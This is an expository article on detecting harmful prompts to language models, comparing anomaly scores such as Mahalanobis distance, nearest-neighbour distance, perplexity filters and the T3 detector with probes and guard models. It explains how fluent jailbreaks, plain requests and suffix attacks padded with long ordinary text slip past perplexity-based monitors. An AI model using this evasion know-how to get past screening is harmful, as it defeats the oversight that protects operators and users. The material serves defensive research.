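# Why unusual prompts are not the same as harmful prompts: the limits of anomaly scores in detecting dangerous requests to language models

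## What do an anomaly score and a harm classifier each measure?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Users direct it with a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole document with a request attached. Some prompts ask for help with fraud, violence or break-ins, so companies that run these models usually screen incoming prompts. They can use two different measurements to do this. An anomaly score measures how much a new prompt differs from a reference set, which is a collection of prompts, usually harmless, chosen to represent ordinary ones. A supervised harm classifier is a model that has learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it estimates how likely a new prompt is to belong with the harmful ones.

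In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the classifier's question as "is this safe?" and the anomaly detector's as "is this something I've seen before?" For prompts, these could be worded more fully as "would answering this do harm?" and "have I seen text like this?" One answer doesn't determine the other, so there are four possible combinations: familiar and harmless, familiar and harmful, unusual and harmless, and unusual and harmful.

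| | Ordinary text | Unusual text |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "What can I cook for six people with a bag of lentils?" | "Retell my shopping list as a chess match that the lentils lose." |
| **Harmful** | A one-line question in everyday English about reading another person's private messages in secret | The same question in a home-made cipher, or with a long run of random characters after it |

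An anomaly score sorts prompts by column. Whoever runs the screen wants to sort them by row.

People still use anomaly scores because nobody has to collect harmful examples first. The scores might also catch harms that nobody foresaw. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) ties this hope to the claim that attack prompts must depart from ordinary language.

### From a prompt to a single vector

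Most of the scores below are computed from vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), assigns each token a starting vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's hidden state at a given layer as its starting vector plus the outputs of every attention block and feed-forward block up to and including that layer. Attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. The hidden state has several thousand entries. Researchers often read it from a layer around the middle of the stack, such as layer 14 of 32 in one of Sadeghi and Becker's models.

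A prompt of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer, but a distance formula takes one vector per prompt. The simplest solution is to keep only the last token's hidden state, because information flows forward through the text and only that state can draw on the entire prompt. Mean pooling instead averages the vectors of all tokens, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each entry across all tokens.

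The evidence is mixed on whether to use the last token or pool across tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than max pooling in all three of their models. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found the last token consistently poor, probably because the signs of a high-stakes conversation are scattered throughout it. Feng and colleagues got their best results from the last token, but only in a model they had already trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe at that position. In the same model without that training, the choice hardly mattered. So the vector that represents the prompt depends on the model's training, and two detectors with the same formula can give different results because they read different vectors.

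### Three anomaly scores

**Mahalanobis distance.** Let μ be the mean of the reference set's vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely the set spreads in each direction. The distance of a new vector h is

D(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, also give the square of this quantity as a sum over directions, which is easier to read:

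D(h)² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₙ²/λₙ

Here yᵢ is how far h lies from the mean along the i-th principal axis of the reference set, and λᵢ is the set's variance along that axis. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A prompt 10 units from the mean along the wide axis gets a distance of 1. A prompt 5 units from the mean along the narrow axis gets a distance of 5, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

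Dividing by a small variance magnifies small departures, and Kamoi and Kobayashi showed how much this can contribute to the score. They took an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes and split its 512 axes into the nine with the largest variance and the remaining 503. The nine axes were enough to identify the class with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 reached 20.5%. Yet the 503 axes alone detected pictures from a different collection (house numbers in street photographs) as well as all 512 did. The distance's ability to detect these pictures therefore came from features nearly useless for classification. The result is from 2020 and concerns photographs, but the same arithmetic applies to prompts, so the score rises with any departure along an axis on which the reference prompts barely vary, whatever that axis encodes.

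**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced this score for neural image classifiers. The procedure scales every vector to length 1, measures the straight-line distance from the new vector z to each vector in the reference set, sorts the distances, and keeps the k-th smallest:

r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

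Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for one collection of 50,000 training images and k = 200 for another. The formula is attractive because it assumes nothing about the shape of the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance treats the set as one cloud around one centre, which can produce badly misleading scores. If the reference prompts form two clusters, say recipes and tax questions, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and a prompt at that mean gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. But its nearest neighbours are all far away, so r(z) is large.

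Either distance needs a threshold before it can flag anything. Feng and colleagues report that typical Mahalanobis distances in their data run from 50 to 100, so a distance means little by itself. The usual method sets the threshold from the reference set alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scores every reference item, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share α of them lies above it. With 10,000 reference prompts and α = 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th score. This keeps the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, near 1% as long as new harmless prompts resemble the reference set, but guarantees nothing about other harmless prompts.

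**Perplexity.** This score needs no hidden states. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity turns the average surprise into one number. For a text of T tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to guess among 100 equally likely tokens. The implicit reference set is the text the model learned from. Feng and colleagues make it explicit by further training a model only on safe conversations, so that surprise is measured relative to them. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the same method to computer logs, using a model trained on normal entries, and states that the method depends on attacks differing from normal activity in vocabulary, syntax and context.

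Perplexity is far from a measure of meaning, as three short sentences from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) show. Under the older model GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Reversing the meaning to "This film is bad" raises it to 237, while keeping the meaning but adding a typo, "This film is goodd", raises it to 1,045.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found the same gap with real prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set a perplexity threshold at the highest value reached by any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The filter was meant to catch the machine-made gibberish that attackers append to requests, and it caught nearly all of it. But on average over five models, it also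 flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions from a standard test collection, and about 9% when they scored the text in windows of ten tokens. Those harmless instructions scored higher than every plain harmful request in AdvBench. Code, web addresses and mathematics are likely causes, since they have naturally high perplexity according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

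When only a few tokens in a long conversation are odd, the many predictable ones dilute their effect on the average. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity performed poorly on such conversations.

### Two kinds of harm classifier

A probe is a small supervised classifier that reads a language model's hidden states. In its simplest form it has one weight per entry of the hidden state h, and it outputs

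p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists in finding weights that give harmful examples high values and harmless examples low ones. There is also a direct formula for a good set of weights, which Sadeghi and Becker use for other concepts. Applied to harm it reads

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

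with Σ now the average spread within the two classes. The inverse covariance matrix is the same ingredient that the Mahalanobis distance uses. What the distance lacks is μ_harmful, the mean of the harmful examples. Without it the score can only grow in every direction away from the centre of the reference set, whereas a probe's score rises along one direction, falls along the opposite one, and does not change at all when a prompt moves sideways, however strange it becomes.

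Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its hidden states. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are medium-sized language models.

A guard model is one of these larger monitors, a separate language model trained to label prompts or conversations as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023 by checking each text against a written list of risk categories. Guard models work from the text alone. The four that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares had no access to the hidden states of the model they were protecting.

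A harm classifier measures harm as its written policy and training labels define it. Qwen (2025), the team behind the Qwen language models, trained its guard model Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. Its policy has nine categories for prompts, including violence, self-harm, exposure of personal data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics". Another developer could choose different categories, and Qwen criticizes existing guard models for following conflicting policies. For disputed cases, it added a third label, "controversial", to safe and unsafe. The classifier's decisions also depend on the mix of training examples. When the team doubled the share of safe samples in training, the guard model began to pass borderline prompts that it had previously marked unsafe.

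A supervised classifier can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. If "bomb" occurs only in unsafe examples, a list of forbidden words will fit the data well, and *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard that relies on keywords will turn away many harmless users. The Qwen team countered this with pairs of prompts that had nearly the same wording, one asking how to make a bomb and the other how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not treat "how to make" as evidence of danger. McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples whose labels were too easy to predict from simple word counts.

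### How to read the test results

Anomaly scores and harm classifiers both assign each prompt a number, so researchers can evaluate them with the same metric. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues compared 2,000 toxic texts with 10,000 safe ones, using vectors from a separate text encoder to measure each text's distance from the centre of the safe texts. In random pairs of toxic and safe texts, the toxic one was further out about 94% of the time by Mahalanobis distance (AUROC 0.944) and 73% by straight-line distance (AUROC 0.733).

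A value below 0.5 means that harmless prompts tend to score higher than harmful ones. At 0.3, the harmless prompt has the higher score in 70 of 100 pairs, so on an anomaly score the harmful prompts usually look more ordinary. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.3 into 0.7, but knowing that it needs reversing requires labelled harmful prompts, which anomaly scores were meant to make unnecessary.

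AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working filter uses only one. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags, is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless prompts the same threshold flags. Feng and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate α first. They choose the threshold t so that P(S(x) > t) = α for safe conversations, where S(x) is the score, and then report P(S(x) > t) for unsafe ones. Their main results use α = 1%. FPR@95 is the share of harmless prompts flagged when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones.

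An invented test with 100 harmless and 20 harmful prompts shows how far these figures can differ. Detector A scores ten of the harmful prompts above 99 of the harmless ones, nine above 90 of them, and the last one below all of them. Detector B scores 18 of the harmful prompts above all the harmless ones and the other two below all of them. Each detector scores the harmful prompt higher in 1,800 of the 2,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

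| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 50% | 90% |
| FPR@95 | 10% | 100% |

With one false alarm allowed, A catches 10 of the 20 harmful prompts and B catches 18. To catch 19, A must flag 10 harmless prompts, while B must flag every harmless prompt. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would want B, and one who must catch almost every harmful prompt would want A.

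Some older work on images counts the other way, which can confuse readers. In Sun and colleagues' paper, the similar label FPR95 is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when it also accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

The gap between the grades also appears in real experiments. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, a broader class than harmful requests because it includes, for example, a patient asking for medical advice. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a 1% false positive rate, it found 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best full language model they tested found 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that the probes could be a first filter, passing doubtful cases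 to a check that takes more computation.

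## Why can a dangerous request in plain words score as typical?

A person can ask for dangerous help in the same language that others use for harmless questions. "How do I get into my email account if I've lost my phone?" and "How do I get into my ex's email account if I've got her phone?" have the same grammar and subject, are almost the same length, and use only common words. The difference in purpose comes from three words. Harmless and dangerous questions about chemistry and medicine are often similar too, because people who want to avoid a poison and people who want to use one need many of the same facts.

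Sometimes the text doesn't reveal the purpose. A dog owner could type "Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs?", and so could a neighbour who wants to poison the dog. No score computed from that sentence alone can tell the two people apart, which limits harm classifiers as much as anomaly scores.

A reader can tell which of the email questions is harmful. A language model's hidden states probably reflect the difference too, or probes for harm couldn't work. But prompts also differ in topic, tone, language, length and format, and an anomaly score adds up all these differences, whether or not they relate to harm. The harmful question gets a high score only if its three words add enough to stand out from the other variation.

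### The best test compares two densities

Suppose an operator is willing to flag 1% of harmless prompts and wants to catch as many harmful ones as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best rule for such problems in 1933. Let f₀(x) be the density of harmless prompts at x, meaning the share of them that lies near x per unit of space, and let f₁(x) be the density of harmful prompts. The likelihood ratio is

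L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the operator should flag the prompts with the highest L(x) until the false positive rate reaches 1%. No other rule with that rate has higher recall.

To prove this, let A be the region that this rule flags and t the ratio at its edge, so that L(x) is at least t inside A and at most t outside. Let B be any other region with the same false positive rate. Switching from A to B gives up the part of A outside B and gains the part of B outside A. Both parts hold the same share s of harmless prompts, because the false positive rates are equal. The part given up holds at least t·s of the harmful prompts, and the part gained holds at most t·s, so the switch can't raise recall.

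An anomaly score does not use f₁. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the goal of such methods as finding regions where normal data have low density, either by estimating f₀ or by computing something that rises and falls with it. If the reference set is Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance D ranks prompts exactly by density, which is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so the most distant prompts have the lowest density.

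Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose there are only four kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Share of harmless prompts | Share of harmful prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 98% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Questions about getting into other people's accounts | 1% | 68% | 68 |
| Poems in a rare dialect | 0.6% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Pasted error logs | 0.4% | 1% | 2.5 |

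An operator who knows how common each kind of prompt is among both harmful and harmless prompts flags the questions about accounts, and catches 68% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. If the operator knows only how common each kind is among harmless prompts, they flag the rarest kinds first, which are the error logs and the poems, and catch 2% at the same false positive rate.

Suppose instead that each kind made up 25% of harmful prompts. The likelihood ratio would then be highest for the rarest kind, so ranking by rarity would be the best rule. It would catch 50% of harmful prompts, while flagging the questions about accounts would catch 25%.

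*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic anomaly detection methods implicitly assume this even spread. Zhao and Saligrama (2009) show in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* that a nearest-neighbour distance can become the most powerful test possible against uniformly distributed anomalies. This requires enough reference data and a threshold taken from the reference set, as described earlier. For anomalies with any other density f₁, they add in a footnote, the score has to weight each distance by f₁ at that point. Someone with only harmless examples doesn't know f₁, so they can't apply this weighting.

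For text, an even spread has a concrete meaning. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of V tokens and somebody writes prompts of T tokens by drawing each token at random. Every string then has probability V⁻ᵀ. If the model's own probabilities describe harmless text, a string with perplexity PPL(x) has probability PPL(x)⁻ᵀ among harmless prompts, and the likelihood ratio is

L(x) = V⁻ᵀ / PPL(x)⁻ᵀ = (PPL(x) / V)ᵀ

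Among prompts of equal length, ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio between harmless text and random tokens, so perplexity is the best possible test for separating the two. But nearly all random strings are gibberish, and a person who wants an answer to a dangerous question has no reason to write gibberish unless it helps to get past the model's refusal.

Nobody knows f₁, and it changes as people think of new things to ask. The lemma assumes two fixed distributions, and *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), which deals with searches for new physics, points out that no single test is the most powerful against every possible alternative. A classifier trained on last year's harmful prompts is not guaranteed to work on next year's. But leaving out f₁ amounts to guessing that harmful prompts are spread evenly, which is a poor guess for requests that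 people write in order to be understood.

### Rarity depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect estimate of the harmless density f₀ wouldn't guarantee that anomalies are detected, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Researchers who trained density models on one collection of photographs had often found that the models didn't flag pictures from a different collection, and many of them had blamed inaccurate density estimates.

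One principle for anomaly detection is that the verdict on an object shouldn't depend on how the object is described, as long as the description loses no information. Densities violate this principle. Suppose 15% of harmless prompts have 10 to 20 tokens and 60% have 100 to 1,000 tokens. Per token of length, the short prompts have the higher density, at 1.5% compared with less than 0.07% for the long ones. On a logarithmic scale, the order reverses, because the short range spans one doubling of length and holds 15% of the prompts, while the long range spans about 3.3 doublings and holds about 18% per doubling. A detector that flags low density would therefore flag the long prompts first on one scale and the short prompts first on the other, even though the prompts are the same.

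In general, if an invertible function g turns x into new coordinates, the density becomes

f_new(g(x)) = f₀(x) / |det J(x)|

where the determinant of J(x), the matrix of g's derivatives, measures how much g stretches space around x. Le Lan and Dinh proved that this leaves almost unlimited freedom. For practically any continuous positive score, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score at every point, so the density can produce any ranking at all. It doesn't help to require that the data keep a familiar shape. In two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates keeps the overall distribution exactly the same, for instance a standard Gaussian, while swapping the densities of one ordinary point and one outlier.

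They also constructed an example in which the density is known exactly. In an image made almost entirely of black pixels, a few white ones stand out to any viewer. But the black pixels were spread over a thousand times more colour space than the white ones, so the two groups had equal density. Only pixels of a particular dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice, had a lower density.

These results prove that bad coordinates exist, though Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely design coordinates to mislead a detector. In practice, the problem comes from coordinates chosen for other reasons. Rotating or stretching the axes doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, but successive layers of a language model change the vectors in more complicated ways. A prompt may therefore look rare at layer 14 and ordinary at layer 20, even with a perfect density for each. An operator can't determine from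 the harmless data alone at which layer rarity goes with harm.

Le Lan and Dinh's proofs apply to continuous vectors and don't carry over directly to text, which consists of separate tokens. But Le Lan and Dinh argue that similar choices arise for text, because its probability depends on its language and on how it is split into tokens.

The likelihood ratio doesn't have this weakness, because a change of coordinates divides f₁ and f₀ by the same factor, which cancels out. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider density ratios more promising, but note that they require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. For prompts, this guess can come from examples of harmful requests. Contrastive scores use such examples to approximate the ratio, by subtracting a prompt's distance to harmful examples from its distance to harmless ones.

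### One harmful direction among a thousand

A simple model lets us calculate exactly how much a detector loses by ignoring f₁. Suppose each prompt becomes a vector of 1,000 numbers. For harmless prompts, every number varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 (a standard Gaussian distribution). Harmful prompts follow the same distribution, except that their first number varies around 4. This gap is wide, since only about one harmless prompt in 30,000 has a first number above 4.

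The logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out as

log L(x) = 4x₁ − 8

The other 999 numbers have the same distribution in both groups, so they cancel out and the best test uses only x₁. The previous section's formula for a probe's weights gives the same direction, because the two means differ only along the first axis. One percent of harmless prompts have x₁ above 2.33. A harmful prompt falls below that value only if it is at least 1.67 standard deviations below the harmful average, which happens about 5% of the time, so recall is about 95%.

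The squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless mean is

D² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²

For a harmless prompt, each square averages 1, so D² averages 1,000. Its standard deviation is √2,000, or about 45, and 1% of harmless prompts exceed 1,107. For a harmful prompt, the first square averages 17 (16 from the shift and 1 from ordinary variation), so D² averages 1,016. The gap of 4 standard deviations along one axis becomes a gap of about a third of a standard deviation in D². Only about 2.5% of harmful prompts exceed 1,107, while flagging 1% of prompts at random would catch 1% of them. The AUROC is 0.998 for the score along the first axis and about 0.60 for the distance.

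The harmful shift adds the same 16 units to D² whatever the number of dimensions, but the ordinary variation grows with every dimension added:

| Dimensions | Average D², harmless | Average D², harmful | Threshold for a 1% false positive rate | Recall of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 23.2 | 58% |
| 100 | 100 | 116 | 135.8 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,016 | 1,107.0 | 2.5% |

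A test along the first axis catches 95% of harmful prompts in all three cases. In 10 dimensions, the average harmful prompt lies beyond the threshold, and distance is a useful detector, though much worse than the best test.

Distance also works in many dimensions if the shift is large enough. With 1,000 dimensions, it would catch half of the harmful prompts if they were shifted a little over 10 standard deviations, and 95% if they were shifted about 14. A narrow reference set can produce shifts this large. If all the harmless prompts are questions about train times, they barely vary along most axes, so almost any other request will be many standard deviations away, including a harmless question about cooking.

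Cutting 1,000 dimensions down to 10 helps only if the operator keeps the right ones. Ten axes chosen at random have a 1% chance of including the harmful one, and without it the distance separates harmful prompts from harmless ones no better than chance. Keeping the axes along which harmless prompts vary most doesn't solve this, because large variance along an axis doesn't indicate harm. The operator needs harmful examples to choose well, and could also use them to train a probe.

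Suppose that one axis in the same model reflects the language of the prompt, the reference set is almost entirely in English, and a harmless prompt in Welsh lies 20 standard deviations from the mean along that axis. This adds 400 to D², raising its average to about 1,400, so the distance flags practically every such prompt. The score along the harmful axis is unaffected and still flags 1% of them.

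If 2% of harmless users wrote in Welsh, the distance's overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. The operator could bring it back to 1% by raising the threshold to about 1,400, but then the detector would flag half the Welsh prompts and almost nothing else. The average harmful prompt scores 1,016, which is more than eight standard deviations below that threshold.

Real hidden states don't form the perfect Gaussian cloud assumed in this simplified model, and harmful prompts about fraud and about explosives are unlikely to share a single shift. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones along many axes at once, the distance score will detect them better than it does in the model. The score along the harmful axis may do worse, because a probe has to estimate that axis from a limited number of labelled examples, while the model supplies it. The figures show that a difference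 large enough for a nearly perfect classifier can have almost no effect on a distance score, but they don't predict recall on real prompts. Measuring that recall requires tests with real detectors.

### What perplexity filters catch

Perplexity filters have a longer record with real prompts. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) studied harmful requests followed by a suffix of machine-generated gibberish, which gets some models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 1,407 such prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except a group whose dummy suffix didn't work as an attack. These prompts resemble random tokens, so perplexity should detect them well.

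Alon and Kamfonas also scored almost 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including chats with GPT-4, reading exercises and requests about computer code. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. High values were typical of single words and short phrases, particularly those with foreign words, mathematics, code, spelling mistakes or odd symbols. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a perplexity filter alone would risk rejecting many harmless prompts. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports perplexities for more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts, measured with the language model Vicuna-13B. The median was 126, but 10% of the prompts were above 884. Perplexities from different models aren't directly comparable, so these figures don't give a false alarm rate for GPT-2.

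Alon and Kamfonas greatly reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on perplexity and length. Length helps because prompts with a suffix are long, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity are very short. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 working machine-made attacks. It depended on labelled attacks to learn which combination of length and perplexity to look for. These examples provided some information about f₁, but only for one kind of attack. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

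A later reproduction, also using GPT-2, obtained nearly identical perplexities for the handwritten jailbreaks, with a typical difference of 0.2%. It also explained why the perplexity of the machine-made attacks fell steadily with length. If a prompt consists of a request r with t_r tokens and a suffix s with t_s tokens, then approximately

log PPL(r + s) = [ t_r · log PPL(r) + t_s · log PPL(s) ] / (t_r + t_s)

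For example, a 10-token request with a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000 have a combined perplexity of about 1,080. If the same suffix follows 1,000 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20, the combined perplexity is only about 22. The reproduction showed this effect in real attacks. As prompts approached 1,000 tokens, those with a working suffix became hard to distinguish from those with a dummy one.

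In the formula, the high score comes entirely from the suffix. A plain harmful request has no suffix, so its perplexity is PPL(r), and the measured values are low. *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that the highest GPT-2 perplexity among AdvBench's direct harmful requests is 175.57. That is lower than the perplexity of every working suffix attack in Alon and Kamfonas's data, and lower than the 237 that GPT-2 gave to "This film is bad" in the previous section. AdvBench contains only one style of request, and plain requests with spelling mistakes or technical terms would probably score higher. But harmless prompts with the same features would score higher too.

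Other tests have also found that perplexity filters do poorly against readable attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a perplexity threshold set using harmless emails worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a perplexity filter flagged none of 100 fluently written jailbreaks at any of five thresholds.

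Researchers who test perplexity filters often assume that plain harmful requests will pass. *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, for example, follows Jain and colleagues in setting the threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench. *HSF* (2024) applies the same rule with a Llama 2 model in place of GPT-2. This is reasonable for a filter meant only to catch suffixes, because the language model may refuse a plain request. But it means that these filters use plain harmful requests as their standard for normal text.

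## Do detectors that know only safe text catch plain harmful requests?

Perplexity filters are meant to catch gibberish, so they haven't failed when they miss plain harmful requests. Other detectors that learn only from safe text aim to catch more than gibberish. The strongest case for them comes from Ganguly and colleagues, who presented the detector T3 at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

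They argue that supervised classifiers have a weakness: a guard model learns from examples of known harms, and no list of harms is ever complete. An attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the list lacks, so the defender has to keep extending it. Safe use is easier to describe, in their view, because ordinary requests, however varied they look, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the space in which a model represents meaning. A detector that learns this region can flag whatever lies outside it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

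To show the concentration, Ganguly and colleagues turned 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for language models, into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Their distances from the mean closely followed the pattern expected of a Gaussian cloud. In a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, 90% of the points lie in a thin shell between about 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre.

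But any Gaussian cloud with that many dimensions forms a thin shell, whatever its points represent. In the previous section's model with 1,000 dimensions, harmless prompts lay about 31.6 from the mean and harmful ones about 31.9, so both groups occupied the same shell. The argument therefore also depends on harmful prompts falling outside the region of safe use. Ganguly and colleagues' claim that attacks must depart from ordinary language is plausible for jailbreaks, which have to get past a refusal. Plain harmful requests contain no trick for doing that, so they are the harder test of the idea.

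### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 first passes each prompt through three sentence encoders, which are separate from the language model that will answer the prompt. Each encoder turns the text into a single vector representing its meaning, and T3 scales every vector to length 1.

For each encoder, T3 then draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. Four features describe how the two sets of balls overlap:

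| Feature | What it measures for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the prompt lies inside at least one reference prompt's ball |
| Density | How many reference prompts' balls contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's own ball contains at least one reference prompt |

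The names come from an older method for comparing two collections of data. The feature called recall is unrelated to a detector's recall.

Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, Ganguly and colleagues split the reference set in half and computed the features between the halves. They then fitted either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the results as several overlapping Gaussian distributions, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of them. A new prompt gets a high anomaly score if its 12 numbers would be unusual for a safe prompt.

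The main reference set had about 40,000 safe texts, but T3 doesn't need that many. Its AUROC approached 0.90 with about 1,000.

### Results by type of harm

On six collections of toxic and hateful text, T3's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Perspective API, a service built to score toxic comments, reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same collections, and the guard model DuoGuard reached 0.79 to 0.89. T3 also scored 0.96 or higher on policy violations in five areas, including computer code and human resources. In these tests, the harmful texts came from different sources than the safe ones, and differences between sources can raise an AUROC even if they are unrelated to harm.

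The results for harmful requests were much more uneven. In the table below, the two T3 figures are for the Gaussian mixture and the one-class SVM. The guard column gives the range across Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters), MD-Judge, DuoGuard, PolyGuard and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Collection | T3, AUROC | Guards, AUROC | T3, recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.78–0.89 | 84% / 83% |
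| JailbreakBench | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.68–0.84 | 46% / 55% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.77–0.88 | 41% / 32% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80–0.89 | 33% / 42% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.71–0.85 | 22% / 12% |
| XSTest | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.78–0.84 | 19% / 12% |

The last column is based on the FPR@95 values that Ganguly and colleagues report. They define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but their values don't fit this definition. The values for AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, are whole numbers of 520ths, such as 82/520 for T3 with the Gaussian mixture. We wouldn't expect a share of safe prompts to follow that pattern. The values apparently follow an older convention from image research and give the share of harmful prompts that pass when 95% of safe prompts pass. Subtracting them from 1 gives recall at a 5% false positive rate.

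T3 beat every guard on AdvBench, but at this threshold it missed most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, which also consists of direct requests. The guards missed many too. PolyGuard caught about 36% of HarmBench at the same false positive rate, no better than T3, although its AUROC was higher.

The comparison may also understate how well some guards perform. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and Ganguly and colleagues converted these outputs into a few fixed scores. When a detector gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of harmless prompts it passes, and nobody can adjust its threshold to reach a 5% false positive rate. PolyGuard takes a prompt together with a response, so the team paired every prompt with the same canned refusal.

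The XSTest row is hard to interpret. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Ganguly and colleagues count their XSTest prompts as attacks without stating which part they used. Their figures imply a set of 210 prompts, which matches neither part. The guards usually ranked these prompts above ordinary instructions, which suggests that most were harmful. If most were harmless, a low score would count in T3's favor.

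The labels used with another collection, WildGuardMix, give anomaly detectors an advantage. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was marked either harmful or adversarial, so this included harmless requests in a strange disguise. T3's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89 on the part with human labels, but some of that score could come from recognising disguises rather than harm.

Two other tests support T3 more strongly. HILL is a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as a student's questions, which should make them look like ordinary educational use. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed only 2 of the 46 HILL prompts at a 5% false positive rate, so a harmful prompt can still look unusual when it has a polite, studious tone. However, all 46 prompts came from the same rewriting method and may share a style that is rare in Dolly, the instruction dataset that supplied the safe prompts.

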